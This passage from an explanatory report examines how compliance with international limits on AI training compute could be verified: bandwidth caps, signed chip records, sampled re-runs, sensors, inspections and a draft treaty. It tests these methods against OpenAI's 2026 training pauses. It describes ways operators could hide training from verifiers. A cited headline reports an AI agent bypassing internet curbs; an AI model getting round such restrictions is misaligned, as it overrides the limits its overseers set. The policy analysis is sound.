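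Limiting the traffic is simpler than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text, but it would be too slow for the corrections that groups must exchange during training.

A rough calculation shows why limiting each group of chips to sending 1 megabyte of data a second could hinder training across groups while still letting the chips run a model. If a group of 128 chips generates 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.8 megabytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights across several groups by the usual method would require each group to send about 200 gigabytes after every step, which would take 2.3 days at the limit. If a new training method needed only a thousandth as much data, this would fall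 to just over three minutes.

Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes for this, and the verifier wouldn't have to see any code. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody added a cable. The limit would also slow legitimate work, because loading a new 200-gigabyte model onto a group would take 2.3 days too, unless inspectors opened a faster link. Each group could still train on its own. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months.

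### Signed records from the chip

A chip could keep its own record of what it ran and sign it with its secret key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this would give the clearest view of a chip's use, since the record could cover the program and the model as well as the power draw. It could also include snapshots of the chip's memory, as Shavit proposed in 2023.

The operator must not be able to change the record before the chip signs it. Rahman and Tajdari say their detector would need readings that nobody can alter on the chip, a signature that prevents old readings from being replayed, and a startup check that the monitoring program is the right one. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that suitable protected readings and monitoring software did not yet exist.

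For chips that lack these protections, Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a separate secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save memory snapshots or control which other chips the accelerator can communicate with. In November 2024, they thought one version could be ready in under two years and could be added to existing chips.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

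A verifier can check a declared job by re-running part of it. The operator hands over the code, the data and saved copies of the model, and the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments to see whether they produce the declared result.

The sampling formula for counting chips also applies to checking declared work. Suppose the 64 million chip-hours of declared work are divided into 64,000 stretches of 1,000 chip-hours. If 1% of the stretches are false, 299 random re-runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The re-runs would take about 299,000 chip-hours, or twelve and a half days on a separate cluster of 1,000 H100s. The false 1% would amount to 640,000 chip-hours, just short of 10^24 operations at the slower rate.

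A matching result shows that the declared job is real, but the operator may have exaggerated how much chip time it took. If a job needs 800 chips and the operator declares 1,000, the other 200 are free for something else. The verifier therefore has to estimate how fast the job could have run. It also has to allow for small differences in the results, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. An operator might hide false work within that tolerance.

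The biggest obstacle is finding somewhere to re-run the computations. A developer won't hand its most valuable code and models to a rival's inspectors, so Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, though they call this "a tall order".

### Reinforcement learning

Training is hardest to distinguish from inference in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. The model writes many answers to a problem, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. A program or another model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch.

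Developers can split a training run so that some chips write answers and others adjust the weights. If a run used 80,000 of the site's chips to write answers and 20,000 to adjust the weights, a perfect detector would report inference on 80,000 chips. A verifier who counted only the other 20,000 would underestimate the run's size by a factor of five. A training limit therefore has to specify whether the compute used to write answers counts towards the total.

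None of the three experiments on real chips lists reinforcement learning among its training jobs. The closest test is by Rahman and Tajdari, who disguised training by mixing it with up to 20 times as much inference. Their detector caught 87–100% of previously unseen disguises of this kind, but the training and inference ran on the same chips. Chips that only generate answers never perform the update that reveals training.

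Network traffic may be a better clue, because the chips that write answers must regularly receive the new weights. Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would also slow the training cycle, since text could leave a group quickly but a new 200-gigabyte model would take days to arrive.

### Six layers of evidence

None of these methods is strong enough alone today, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes developing several in parallel. It considers agreements about computing that uses thousands of chips for months. Verifiers would have to show that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Each of six layers of verification should eventually be able to do all of this, so that verification would still work if one layer failed.

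| Layer | Evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of programs and models | Existing chips may be insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | Nobody has yet shown how to match the traffic to a declared job |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signals, combined with re-running | Needs sensors and a trusted cluster |
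| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

According to the July 2025 report, states could probably get around the first three layers until much more research was done. The 2026 experiments mostly concern the third layer, and they give good reason to think that sensors can detect training. But Kimpson and colleagues' A100 measurements suggest that a verifier can't use power readings for compute accounting unless it can also re-run the work and observe the clock speed.

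The layers may also be less independent than they appear. Whistleblower hotlines, interviews and foreign agents all rely on staff who know about a secret job to disclose it, so all three fail if a government selects only loyal staff.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues rely less on new technology and more on controlling where chips are. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities, at least until chips could provide reliable evidence themselves. The facilities could keep running existing models for users.

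| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute developers have already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve each year and get more out of the same amount.

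Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these chips would take around two years to reach 10^24 operations but about a week to reach 10^22, so an unmonitored cluster could easily carry out a run that needs approval. The limit on cluster size mainly helps enforce the ban on the largest runs, and only if nobody secretly links many small clusters together.

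Enforcing the ban at 10^24 inside monitored sites requires very precise evidence, because the hypothetical site could exceed the limit with about 1% of its monthly chip-hours. Current measurements can't account for as much as 99% of the chips' time, so inspectors would probably have to restrict what the chips can do, for example by limiting their connections.

### Objections and replies

Companies and governments worry most about secrecy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's structure and weights, and even users' text. A probe installed to detect training might therefore also be used for spying. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so a verifier could record much less, and a meter for a whole building would reveal less still. Re-running work is more intrusive because someone has to receive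 the code and data.

Reading the chips' built-in counters barely slows programs, but Rahman and Tajdari mention a more detailed method that makes them take 13 to 54 times as long. Fitting 100,000 chips with their own probes and protecting the probes from tampering would be a large project. Installing one meter per building would be much cheaper but would give weaker evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that verification could hold back innovation and concentrate power. To reduce these risks, it proposes exempting small users and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues can't fully exempt small users, since a limit of 16 chips would affect universities and start-ups. They accept that their agreement would cost industry money, give up useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they believe that the race to superintelligence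 could end in human extinction. Someone who considers that unlikely has little reason to accept such close monitoring.

The proposals' supporters largely agree with critics that the technology is immature. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research. Supporters reply that inspectors don't have to wait for a new chip if they can enter a building, examine the cables and question the staff. An early agreement is therefore technically possible if governments grant that access.

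### OpenAI's pauses as a test

OpenAI announced several pauses in 2026 that outsiders might have wanted to confirm. In August it said it had stopped some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after stopping one training run, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

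Counting or locating the chips would have given the same result before, during and after each pause. Satellite images would have helped little more, because the fans keep turning if the freed chips serve users. A power meter at the right site might have shown a large job stopping. But the August pause allowed other training, so signs of training wouldn't have contradicted OpenAI. Their absence wouldn't have proved much either, because most of a reinforcement-learning run can look like inference. Confirming that the run OpenAI held back hadn't started would have been harder still, because it would have required a full account of OpenAI's chips at every site.

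OpenAI mostly uses other companies' hardware, so its cloud providers had some independent evidence of how it was using the chips. They could have measured changes in power use and network traffic on the servers it rented, but they may not have known which model a job was training. Under a fixed contract, OpenAI's bills would have stayed the same even if its use of the servers changed.

Outsiders could have checked more with OpenAI's help. OpenAI could have published a digital fingerprint of each paused model's weights at the start of the pause and let an auditor compare it with the weights at the end. A match would have shown that this copy hadn't changed, but OpenAI could have trained another copy elsewhere. The auditor would also have needed the job logs from every provider and a way to test them, such as re-running a sample of the jobs.

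The September pause was broader, but it applied only to the "most capable" models, so an alarm that could detect only that training was happening would not have shown a breach. An employee who knew which models were still running could have contradicted the announcement without any new technology. An outsider with no access to the staff, the logs or the cloud providers would have had to trust OpenAI's announcement.
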